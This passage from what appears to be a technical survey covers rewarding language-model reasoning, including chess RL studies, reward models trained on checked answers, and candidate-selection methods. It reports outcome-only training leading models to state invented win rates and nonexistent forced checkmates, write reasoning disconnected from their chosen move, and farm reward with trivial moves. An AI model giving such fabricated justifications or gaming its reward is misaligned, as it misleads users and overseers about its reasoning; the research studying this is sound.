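- Win-rate error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the chance of winning that the model stated and Stockfish's figure.
- Continuation match is the share of the model's predicted follow-up moves that agree with Stockfish's.
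- Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move to which it had given the highest chance of winning.

| Model and training | Best move | Win-rate error | Continuation match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then rewarded for moves | 53.4% | 45.2 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, then rewarded for moves and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 37.6% | 97.8% |
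| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then rewarded for moves | 54.1% | 73.2 | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then rewarded for moves and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Using the simulator to reward only the chess move more than doubled the share of best moves, but the win-rate error rose by 46% in one model and 112% in the other. The Llama model's final move matched its own stated win rates in fewer than a third of positions.

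Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, so their error figures combine false claims with omissions. They also note that the Qwen and Llama models trained on moves alone often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one for every move. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the error reached 100 points and consistency fell to zero, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable win rates. It still found the best move 54.6% of the time.

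However, some of the explanations were false. In one position, the model chose a move that gave check and described a forced checkmate in ten moves, with a winning chance of over 99.99%, but no such checkmate existed. The accuracy of the models' statements about captures also fell, from 39.9% to 21.5% for Qwen and from 46.3% to 12.0% for Llama.

When the team also rewarded accurate claims in the analysis, the explanations improved and the moves were just as good. A program extracted each claim and compared it with Stockfish's analysis. A stated win rate earned full credit if it was within 0.1 points of Stockfish's and none if it was more than 10 points away. The team had run Stockfish on the training positions beforehand, so the extra checks lengthened each training step by only about 3%. The explanations were still very unreliable, with average win-rate errors of more than 20 points.

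A similar experiment on grade-school word problems gave a milder result. Rewarding only the final answer raised the accuracy of a much smaller model from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%, but the share of correct arithmetic steps rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. When the arithmetic and the match were also rewarded, 90.5% of arithmetic steps were correct, 88.9% of final answers matched the reasoning, and 76.3% of final answers were correct.

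### How earlier training changes the result

A model rewarded only for outcomes can still give explanations that match its moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) prepared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for reinforcement learning in two ways. The "Best Move" version learned mainly from examples that give the best move immediately. The "Best Line" version learned mainly from examples that give the next four to six moves by both players, then the change in the engine's evaluation. Both versions then practised four automatically scored tasks: playing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves.

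The two versions ended up about equally strong, with the Best Move version picking the best of five moves 60% of the time and the Best Line version 57%. Another language model scored each reasoning trace out of 10 for how effective and efficient the reasoning was and whether the final move followed from it. During reinforcement learning, the average score fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the Best Move version but rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the Best Line version. In one trace, the Best Move version discussed moving its king and bringing its rooks into play, and then moved a pawn it hadn't mentioned.

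The scores are only a rough guide. The judge's scores for whether the move followed from the reasoning had a correlation of 0.68 with one human expert's scores and 0.43 with another's.

Although the Best Move version's reasoning became less relevant to its choice, both versions made fewer false statements about the board. The share of moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal rose from 48% to 83% for the Best Move version and from 48% to 88% for the Best Line version. Dionisopoulos and colleagues had not rewarded this directly. The improvement is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, because knowing which moves are legal helps a model find a good one, whereas a win rate written beside each move may not.

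Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move version had learned to choose moves without putting its reasons into words, and then wrote text to go with the move it had already chosen. The Best Line examples may have taught the other version to work through a sequence of moves in writing. If so, the examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning can affect its explanations as much as the reward does.

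### How simulators go wrong

A simulator is a simplified model, so its result can differ from what would really happen. Physics simulators, for example, usually advance in short time steps and make a small error at each one. Euler's method, the simplest, calculates the position and speed at the end of a step from those at the start. The energy of a weight on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but this method multiplies it by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. If ωh is 0.1, the simulated energy after 100 steps is 2.7 times the true value.

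A designer can test for this by halving the step and simulating the same period again. The energy then comes out 1.65 times too high instead of 2.7 times, so the result depends strongly on the step length. More generally, a designer can rescore a sample of proposals with a slower, more accurate simulator, or try some of them in reality. The sample should include the highest-scoring proposals, since they are the most likely to have benefited from an error. Kim's team similarly trained with the neural network's estimates and then judged the moves with Stockfish.

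The starting states may also cover too few situations. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained mostly on positions from the middle and end of games, and their best model played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. They suspect it had seen too few openings. They also tested their models on 600 checkmate problems with unusual arrangements of pieces. The Best Move version solved 7.0% of these before reinforcement learning and 5.3% after, although its accuracy at picking the best of five moves had doubled. Testing on starting states that differ in kind from the training ones can expose this weakness, which a random split of the same data would miss.

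A policy can also score well without doing what the designer wanted. In the spring simulation, a policy rewarded for throwing the weight as far as possible could wait while the energy grew. In chess, Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained one model only on playing a move, without a list of legal moves. The share of trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling the king back and forth, rose from 4% to 55%.

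The scoring helps explain this. The share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, while the average quality of the legal moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If an illegal move scores zero, the average score per position doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43. An edge-pawn move is usually legal and rarely disastrous, so it usually earns some reward. Training on all four tasks together reduced the problem.

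An average score would have hidden this behaviour. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found it by looking at the moves and then counting the suspicious ones. Plotting legality and quality separately would also have revealed it. In a physical simulator, the equivalent check is that each high-scoring run conserves energy and that no object passes through another.

### A good result can have a bad explanation

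Even a perfect simulator scores only what it runs. When Kim's team rewarded only moves, the network received the chosen move without the reasoning behind it, so a sound analysis and an invented checkmate received the same reward if they led to the same move. This is likely in chess puzzles, where a move that gives check is often strong. A model can do well by favouring checks and then claiming a forced win, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues saw in some traces. This strategy is the chess equivalent of solution B, and it fails when the check gains nothing.

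The simulator can still help test the stated reasons if they imply specific predictions. If a trace includes the claim that a knight move wins a rook, a reviewer can play out the line in the engine to check. If a control plan supposedly works because friction slows the arm, a designer can remove the friction from the simulation and run the plan again. If the arm still stops in the right place, the stated reason was wrong. A claim such as "this improves the position" is too vague to test this way. Confirming a prediction shows that the claim is true, but the model may have chosen the move for another reason.

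## Training a reward model on checked answers

Most automatic checks need something a person prepared for each problem, such as a reference answer, gold evidence or a test suite. A new question from a user usually has none of these. An outcome reward model can still score an answer to it, because it has learned from past verdicts to estimate the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that developers can also use these models in fields where reference answers are hard to get.

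### The recipe

1. Take a set of problems with reference answers and set some whole problems aside for testing.
2. Sample many solutions to each remaining problem from the policy whose solutions the reward model will later score.
3. Run the answer checker on every solution. Label the solution 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not.
4. Train a language model to predict the label from the problem and the whole solution. An extra output gives the prediction as a number r between 0 and 1.
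5. Use r to score solutions to new problems. This step needs no reference answers.

Holding out whole problems matters because accepted solutions to a problem usually share the same final answer. A reward model can memorize that answer and accurately score other solutions to the same problem without learning anything that helps with a new problem.

Training usually minimizes *binary cross-entropy*. For a solution with label y, the loss is

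loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

and the developer averages this over all the solutions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive. If the model can't tell ten solutions apart and seven of them have the label 1, the loss is lowest when it gives all ten a score of 0.7.

Here are the labels that the numerical checker from the first section would give the four solutions to "Write 16/64 as a fraction in lowest terms".

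| Solution | Label | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16, answers 1/4 | 1 | Higher scores for a valid method |
| B: crosses out the sixes, answers 1/4 | 1 | Higher scores for crossing out shared digits |
| C: divides by 8, answers 2/8 | 1 | Higher scores for stopping too early |
| D: divides by 16, answers "one quarter" | 0 | Lower scores for answers in words |

A and D have the same working but opposite labels, so the reward model can distinguish them only by the form of the answer.

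The effect of B depends on the other training problems. The checker accepts the result of crossing out digits for 4 of the 360 fractions of this form. If the training problems cover all 360 evenly, and the reward model recognizes the method but not the particular fraction, it will learn to score the method at 4/360, or about 1%. If 16/64 is the only such problem, it will learn to score the method at 100%. An outcome reward model can therefore learn to give low scores to flawed reasoning that nobody labelled, if the same reasoning usually leads to wrong answers elsewhere in the data.

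Random labelling errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose the checker has the same false positive rate f and false negative rate n for every solution. A solution with probability p of being correct then gets the label 1 with probability f + (1 − f − n)p. With f at 5% and n at 10%, this is 0.05 + 0.85p. Scores then range from 0.05 to 0.90, but solutions more likely to be correct still score higher. Errors like the one on D are worse because they follow a pattern that the reward model can learn.

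### An early test on school mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues were among the first to train a reward model on checked answers. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used 7,500 for training. They trained a version of GPT-3 on the human-written solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, or about 750,000 solutions. They labelled each sampled solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer and trained a separate copy of the model to predict the labels.

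Cobbe and colleagues trained the policy on the human solutions for only two passes, because with further training its own solutions became too similar to one another. The reward model predicted after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the final answer would be marked correct. This worked better than a single prediction at the end. They suspect that it encouraged the model to judge the reasoning throughout rather than memorize the answers. They used squared error as the loss and found that cross-entropy made almost no difference.

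When the reward model chose among 100 solutions from a model with 6 billion parameters, the result was slightly better than a single answer from a model with 175 billion. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger. But generating 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one with the large model, not counting the scoring, because computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The reward model brought no benefit when there were few training problems, probably because it memorized answers.

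Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions in the training data reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. These solutions were labeled correct, but the reward model didn't always score them highly. In one example they highlighted, it gave a low score to a solution with a correct answer and a faulty explanation, as expected if similar faults usually led to wrong answers. But small reward models worked well even on solutions from much larger policies, which they took as a sign that reward models may often rely on rough cues.

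Accuracy rose as the small reward model ranked more candidates, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores very highly.

### Collecting solutions in rounds

Cobbe's team sampled all its training solutions from one fixed policy. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected them in three rounds of 16 per problem. After each round, they retrained the policy with the correct solutions added to its training data, so the next 16 came from a better policy. They kept all the solutions, correct and incorrect, to train the reward model.

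They also trained it on pairs, with a method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Each pair contains a correct solution y⁺ and an incorrect solution y⁻ to the same problem, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log[V(y⁺)/G(y⁺)] − β log[V(y⁻)/G(y⁻)])

V(y) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the text of a solution, and G(y) is the probability assigned by the model its training started from. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the reward model may move from its starting point. Training therefore makes correct solutions more probable relative to incorrect ones. For the four solutions to 16/64, the pairs rank A, B and C each above D. No pair compares A with B, so this problem does not train the reward model to favor sound reasoning.

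*V-STaR* was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods of self-training and verification on mathematics, and 4 to 12 points more accurate on programming. Collecting all 48 solutions per problem in one round worked less well than collecting them over three rounds. A fourth round on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, added only 0.3 points.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained a reward model in Cobbe's style on the same data as one of their DPO models. On GSM8K, the reward model's results stopped improving once it had more than four candidates to rank, while the DPO model's kept improving up to about 16. Both models used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, so the comparison may not hold for full training. The DPO score is the probability of the whole text, which tends to fall as the text gets longer, so a developer who uses it should check whether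 it favours short solutions.

### Labels from a theorem prover

A theorem prover can supply the labels instead of an answer key. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to translate mathematical statements and proofs into Lean, then trained two reward models to predict whether Lean would compile the result. For one, they used only the final result, so they labelled every step of a failed translation "incorrect". For the other, they labelled the steps before the first error "correct" and the rest "incorrect". The loss was otherwise the same. They later trained both reward models further on the outputs of an improved translator.

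The table shows how often each reward model picked a translation that compiled from several candidates.

| Test set | Final result | First error | Final result, further training | First error, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theorems | 34.1% | 36.1% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Random theorems | 27.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary mathematics questions | 28.1% | 30.1% | 35.1% | 37.1% |

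Knowing where the first error occurred added 2 to 3 points, and further training on newer outputs added 3 to 7. A larger share of the newer outputs were successes, so the second gain may come partly from better-balanced labels.

Lean is slow, so a reward model that predicts its verdict can be useful even when Lean is available. When Lu and colleagues used a reward model instead of Lean to select the translator's training examples, the share of random theorems that compiled rose from 21.9% to 25.9%. Selecting the examples with Lean raised the share to 26.2%.

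A translation that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. Human experts reviewed 60 translations whose statements compiled. In half of these, the proof compiled too. The experts judged 75% of that half faithful, and 50% of the other half. A reward model that perfectly predicted which translations Lean accepts would therefore approve many unfaithful ones.

### Labelling answers or labelling steps

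Lightman and colleagues compared an outcome reward model with a process reward model, which scores each step, on the competition problems in MATH. Both started from GPT-4. The outcome reward model learned from 100 solutions per problem, labelled by their final answers. The process reward model learned from the 800,000 human step labels described in the first section, and its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. Given the same 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked one with a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model. The gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew.

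However, the two models were trained on different data. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. The labellers had worked mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had scored highly, and only 14.2% of the solutions they saw ended in the correct answer. The result could therefore reflect a better choice of examples as well as more detailed labels.

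Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate these effects, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a much smaller policy and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step up to the first mistake, from the large model
- one label for the whole solution, which is "correct" only if the large model accepts every step
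- one label for the whole solution, from an answer checker.

Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The large model supplied both the step labels and one set of whole-solution labels, so the difference between those two results shows the value of knowing where a mistake is.

Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than labels from the answer checker. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which the answer checker labels as good. If they are right, solutions like B make a reward model worse at finding correct answers. But the large model had learned from human labels, so its own labels may also have passed on other useful knowledge.

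The full-size models were also tested on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions to each. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions and the outcome reward model for 63.8%, while taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. The outcome reward model's lead over the most common answer came entirely from the two AMC mathematics competitions, and it did worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

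Later studies mostly found that step labels help a reward model choose a solution. Liu and colleagues list five studies in which process reward models beat outcome reward models. The gap was smallest in the study by Uesato's team on grade-school problems, where final-answer errors fell only from 14.8% to 14.1%, but reasoning errors fell from 4.4% to 3.5%. Adding outcome labels to step labels can also improve accuracy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that doing so with one step-based method raised average accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.1% to 73.4%, and that a new way of combining the two kinds of labels raised it to 74.4%.

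Liu and colleagues find no clear advantage in using process reward models to train a policy. In *PRIME* (2026), however, a reward that scored the reasoning as well as the final answer raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.12% to 41.70%.

### Reward models that write out their judgement

A *generative reward model* answers in words, whereas the reward models of Cobbe and Lightman output only numbers. In the simplest version, which *ScalePRM* (2025) describes, the model reads the problem and solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". In other versions, the model writes an analysis before answering. The probability that the model assigns to "Yes" can serve as the score.

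Liu and colleagues compare generative reward models, which write an analysis of each candidate solution, with reward models that output only a number, all built on the same base model. In one experiment on MATH-500, a generative model choosing from 32 solutions chose a correct one for 44.6% of problems, against about 39% for a model that output only a number. The generative model needs much more computation because it writes an analysis of every candidate.

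Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, trained a generative reward model that can also run Python code to check calculations. They sampled eight solutions per question, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer, and dropped questions whose solutions were all right or all wrong. A language model then wrote analyses of the solutions, and the team kept those whose verdict matched the label. They trained the reward model on 15,000 of these analyses, then on 50,000 more examples by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 otherwise.

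This 4-billion-parameter reward model chose a correct solution for 79.0% of MATH-500 problems when given 128 solutions to each. The best outcome reward model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, did so for 55.4%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the method, because the outcome reward models were existing models trained on other data. Zhang and colleagues also tested their starting model, Qwen3-4B, with a prompt and no further training, and it scored 72.4%. The training therefore added less than 7 percentage points.

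The reward model is prompted to judge whether the solving process is correct, but its training rewards agreement with a label that depends only on the final answer. Suppose it reads solution B closely, notices that crossing out the sixes is invalid and answers "False". The label is "True" because 1/4 is correct, so the analysis would be discarded in the first stage of training and penalized in the second. An analysis that missed the mistake and approved the solution would earn the full reward.

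A generative reward model may also work out the answer itself and then pick the candidate that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) warns that beating a majority vote doesn't show whether a model is doing this or judging the candidates. The difference matters when a developer uses the reward model on problems that the model can't solve.

Choosing among candidate solutions still helps strong policies. *GenSelect* (2025) reports that newer outcome reward models have continued to bring gains as policies have improved. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), using a language model to score whole solutions raised accuracy on two mathematics competitions, by 18.5 points on AIME and 21.3 points on HMMT.

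### Can reward models judge formal proofs?

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a prover in training gets no reward for a proof that fails only at the last step. A reward model could in principle give partial credit. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing models can judge proofs well enough, using 250 pairs that each contain one correct and one incorrect proof. They prompted the models rather than training them on Lean's verdicts.

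Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%, but this result may be biased because the model had helped write the incorrect proofs. No model trained specifically to write Lean proofs scored above 24.4%. One of these, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, mostly chose the first proof, so it was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% of the time when the correct proof came second.

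Ulusan and colleagues tested whether models could pick the correct proof from pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof. Two models trained to judge answers almost always rejected "proofs" written in Python instead of Lean, but when the incorrect proof was long and elaborate, they picked the correct one only 0% and 2% of the time. Lean can already reliably tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. Partial credit would require ranking two failed proofs by how close they came to being correct, and the study doesn't show whether any model can do this.

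### Choices in building the training set

The share of solutions labelled correct depends on how hard the problems are for the policy. Lightman's team did not adjust this share when training their outcome reward model. Balancing the labels makes it harder for the model to do well by always predicting the more common label, but it changes what the scores mean. Suppose half of the training solutions are correct, but only 10% of solutions are correct in use. A score of 0.8 means the odds that a solution is correct are 4 to 1 in training, but 4 × (10/90), or about 0.44 to 1, in use, which is a probability of 31%. The ranking of solutions stays the same, so this matters mainly to a developer who accepts every solution above a fixed score.

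The number of solutions sampled per problem varies widely. *AgentV-RL* used 8, Cobbe's team used 100, and Lightman's team used up to 200 in its smaller experiment. A problem that the policy always or never solves gives no contrast between right and wrong solutions. When the budget is limited, it makes sense to sample a few solutions to every problem and then take more for problems with mixed results.

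The reward model should be trained on solutions from the policy whose solutions it will score. Liu and colleagues observe that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models tend to write longer responses. They cite a study in which reward models lost up to 7% in accuracy on another model's solutions. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they built the reward model from the policy rather than from the original pretrained model.

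A developer who keeps training the policy will also have to collect new solutions. The results of *V-STaR* and of Lu's team both support collecting them in rounds. No fixed interval suits every project, but a small test can show when new solutions are needed. After each substantial change to the policy, the developer can sample solutions to the test problems, check them against the reference answers, and see whether the reward model is still as accurate.

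### Signs of trouble

A reward model can have high overall accuracy and still be useless for ranking solutions to the same problem. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A reward model that scores every solution to an easy problem 0.9 and every solution to a hard one 0.1 will classify 90% of solutions correctly, but it gives all solutions to a given problem the same score. A better measure is how often it scores a correct solution higher than an incorrect one to the same problem.

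Published benchmarks of reward models can't replace this test. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, had correlations of only −0.4 to 0.4 with how well reward models chose among solutions.

A reward model's score may depend on a solution's length or style. One test is to compare solutions to the same problem that have the same label, and see whether the longer ones score higher. Another is to rewrite some solutions without changing the mathematics, for example by adding a wordy introduction or changing "1/4" to "one quarter", and score them again. Reward models can be very sensitive to wording. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. If the model compares candidates side by side, their order also needs testing, since *Selecting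 or Solving?* found that weak verifiers gave more attention to an answer's position than to the video it was about.

Another warning sign is that accuracy falls as the reward model gets more candidates to choose from. Cobbe's team saw this beyond 400 candidates. Lightman's team saw a slight fall on the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, where most candidates were correct but the outcome reward model still picked some wrong ones. Plotting test accuracy against the number of candidates shows when adding more stops helping.

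These tests all rely on final answers, so none of them shows whether the reward model's score reflects the reasoning. To test that, a person has to find some solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and pair each with a sound solution to the same problem. If the reward model scores the sound solutions no higher than the flawed ones, it can't help a developer who needs valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

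## Choosing among candidate solutions

A system can choose among candidate solutions by ranking them with a reward model, but some other methods don't need one. Every method can fail, either because no candidate is correct or because the system picks an incorrect one when a correct one is available.

### The methods on one example

Suppose a model attempts the exercise "Write 16/64 as a fraction in lowest terms" eight times, and a reward model scores each attempt.

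| Answer | Candidates | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/8 | 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer, which here is 2/8. It needs a way to tell which answers are the same, but no scores or reference answer. That comparison can be wrong, just as an answer checker can. For example, comparing by value would merge 2/8 and 1/4 into one group of seven. Voting is of little use for programs or essays, because two of them rarely match.

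*Best-of-N* returns the candidate with the highest score. Here that is 1/5, since one overrated candidate is enough to mislead it.

*Weighted voting* adds up the scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total, 1/4. A variant called *pessimistic verification* takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for small groups:

average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

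N is the number of candidates, n is the number that gave this answer, and α sets the size of the penalty. When α is 0.5, 1/4 gets 0.44, 1/5 gets 0.38 and 2/8 gets 0.04.

*Cluster reranking* keeps only the candidates with the most common answers and returns the highest-scoring one. If it keeps two answers, it drops the answer 1/5 and returns 1/4.

*Filtering* runs each candidate through a pass-or-fail check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and returns one that passes. For this exercise, a short program could test whether the fraction equals 16/64 and is in lowest terms. Only 1/4 would pass. If no candidate passes, the system returns nothing.

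### How the methods compare

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared four of these methods on 32 candidates per problem. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters generated the candidates, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored them.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
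| A single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On all three mathematics benchmarks, best-of-N did worse than the vote, and the two methods that combine votes and scores did better. The gains over the vote are small. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a two-point gain there amounts to less than one problem. Scoring the candidates took about 2% as much computation as generating them, compared with over 150% for scoring with a generative reward model.

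An older experiment supports combining voting with scoring, provided that the scorer is good. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced cluster reranking, which scores only the most common answers, and tested it on 64 candidates for each MATH problem. With the large version of Google's PaLM 2, voting solved 55.2% of problems, scoring every candidate solved 57.0%, and cluster reranking with the eight most common answers solved 58.8%. When a smaller version both generated and scored the candidates, voting did best, at 38.8%, and cluster reranking reached 36.6%.

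A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a trained scorer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that none of 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, dataset and model beat plain voting after correction for multiple comparisons. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. One signal, the probability a model assigned to its answer, correlated positively with correctness when the model's reasoning mode was off and negatively when it was on.

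### Coverage and selection

The accuracy of any of these methods is the probability that at least one candidate is correct, multiplied by the probability that the system picks a correct candidate when there is one.

The first is *coverage*, the same quantity as pass@k for programs. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

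coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The accuracy achieved by choosing among existing candidates cannot exceed coverage. According to *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), this limit holds whether or not the samples are independent, and only new candidates can raise it.

The second probability depends on the method. For a filter, let f be the false positive rate and t the true positive rate, which is the share of correct candidates that it accepts. A sample is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

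precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

N does not appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the filter accepts something, but an accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that picking at random among the accepted candidates succeeds with probability

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The table applies this to a filter that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones.

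| Samples | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Accuracy, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |

On the harder problem, 100 samples contain a correct answer 87% of the time, but the system returns a correct answer only 16% of the time. The filter accepts about five wrong candidates for every correct one.

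Reaching 90% on this problem with the same t would require a false positive rate of about 0.2%. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but it would also reject more correct answers. If the filter accepted 45% of correct candidates and 0.1% of wrong ones, its precision would be 90%, and it would need about 100 samples on average to accept one, compared with about 9 before. Drawing more samples can make up for rejected correct answers, but not for the accuracy lost when the filter accepts wrong ones.

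These formulas apply to one problem at a time, and putting a benchmark's average p into them gives overly optimistic results. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in a MATH sample 27% of the time on average. If every problem were that hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Precision falls short for the same reason. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment on GSM8K with a small model that was right 20.9% of the time. Choosing from 32 samples with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%, which equals coverage. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced it to 53.1%. This is below the 70% that the formula gives if every problem has the average p, because wrong candidates greatly outnumber correct ones on the hard problems. With 30% of verdicts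 flipped, accuracy was 28.7%, well below the 45.5% from a majority vote with no verifier.

### More votes for a wrong answer

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and a different wrong answer on each remaining attempt. A vote of 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample, even though at least one of the 100 is almost certainly correct.

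Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, define the "modal ceiling" as the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. They measured it by sampling 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a 1-billion-parameter model. Coverage rose to 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The vote did better because the correct answer can win with a small share of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered.

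Wrong answers to a problem are often the same. Althoubi compared models with reasoning mode on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. This did limited harm overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the choice of answer mattered. Different models can also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and the majority vote on 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

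Knowing in advance which problems not to vote on would help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, a vote among 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most of the hard science problems tested. Agreement among a few early samples, which can all share the same wrong answer, did not identify those problems, and neither did the model's uncertainty about each word.

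### More candidates for a flawed scorer

A reward model can in principle select a correct answer that only a minority of samples reach. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy rose much less, from 40.50% to 41.41%, with the voting or reward-model method that gained the most.

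*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens and what determines the limit. Any score can serve as a filter that accepts every candidate above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. Best-of-N with a very large N behaves like a filter with a very high threshold, because the winner comes from the top of the score range. The limit on its accuracy therefore depends on the ratio of t to f as f approaches zero. For a problem with p = 0.02, the limit is 90% only if a correct candidate is about 440 times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score. The limit does not depend on how well the scorer separates ordinary candidates.

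Best-of-N accuracy with a few samples is a poor guide to accuracy with many. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples, after which their results diverged. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results are compatible with almost any eventual accuracy, from zero to 100%. They also show that accuracy can fall as N grows only if the verifier ranks candidates badly in some range of scores, for example by giving its highest scores to wrong answers.

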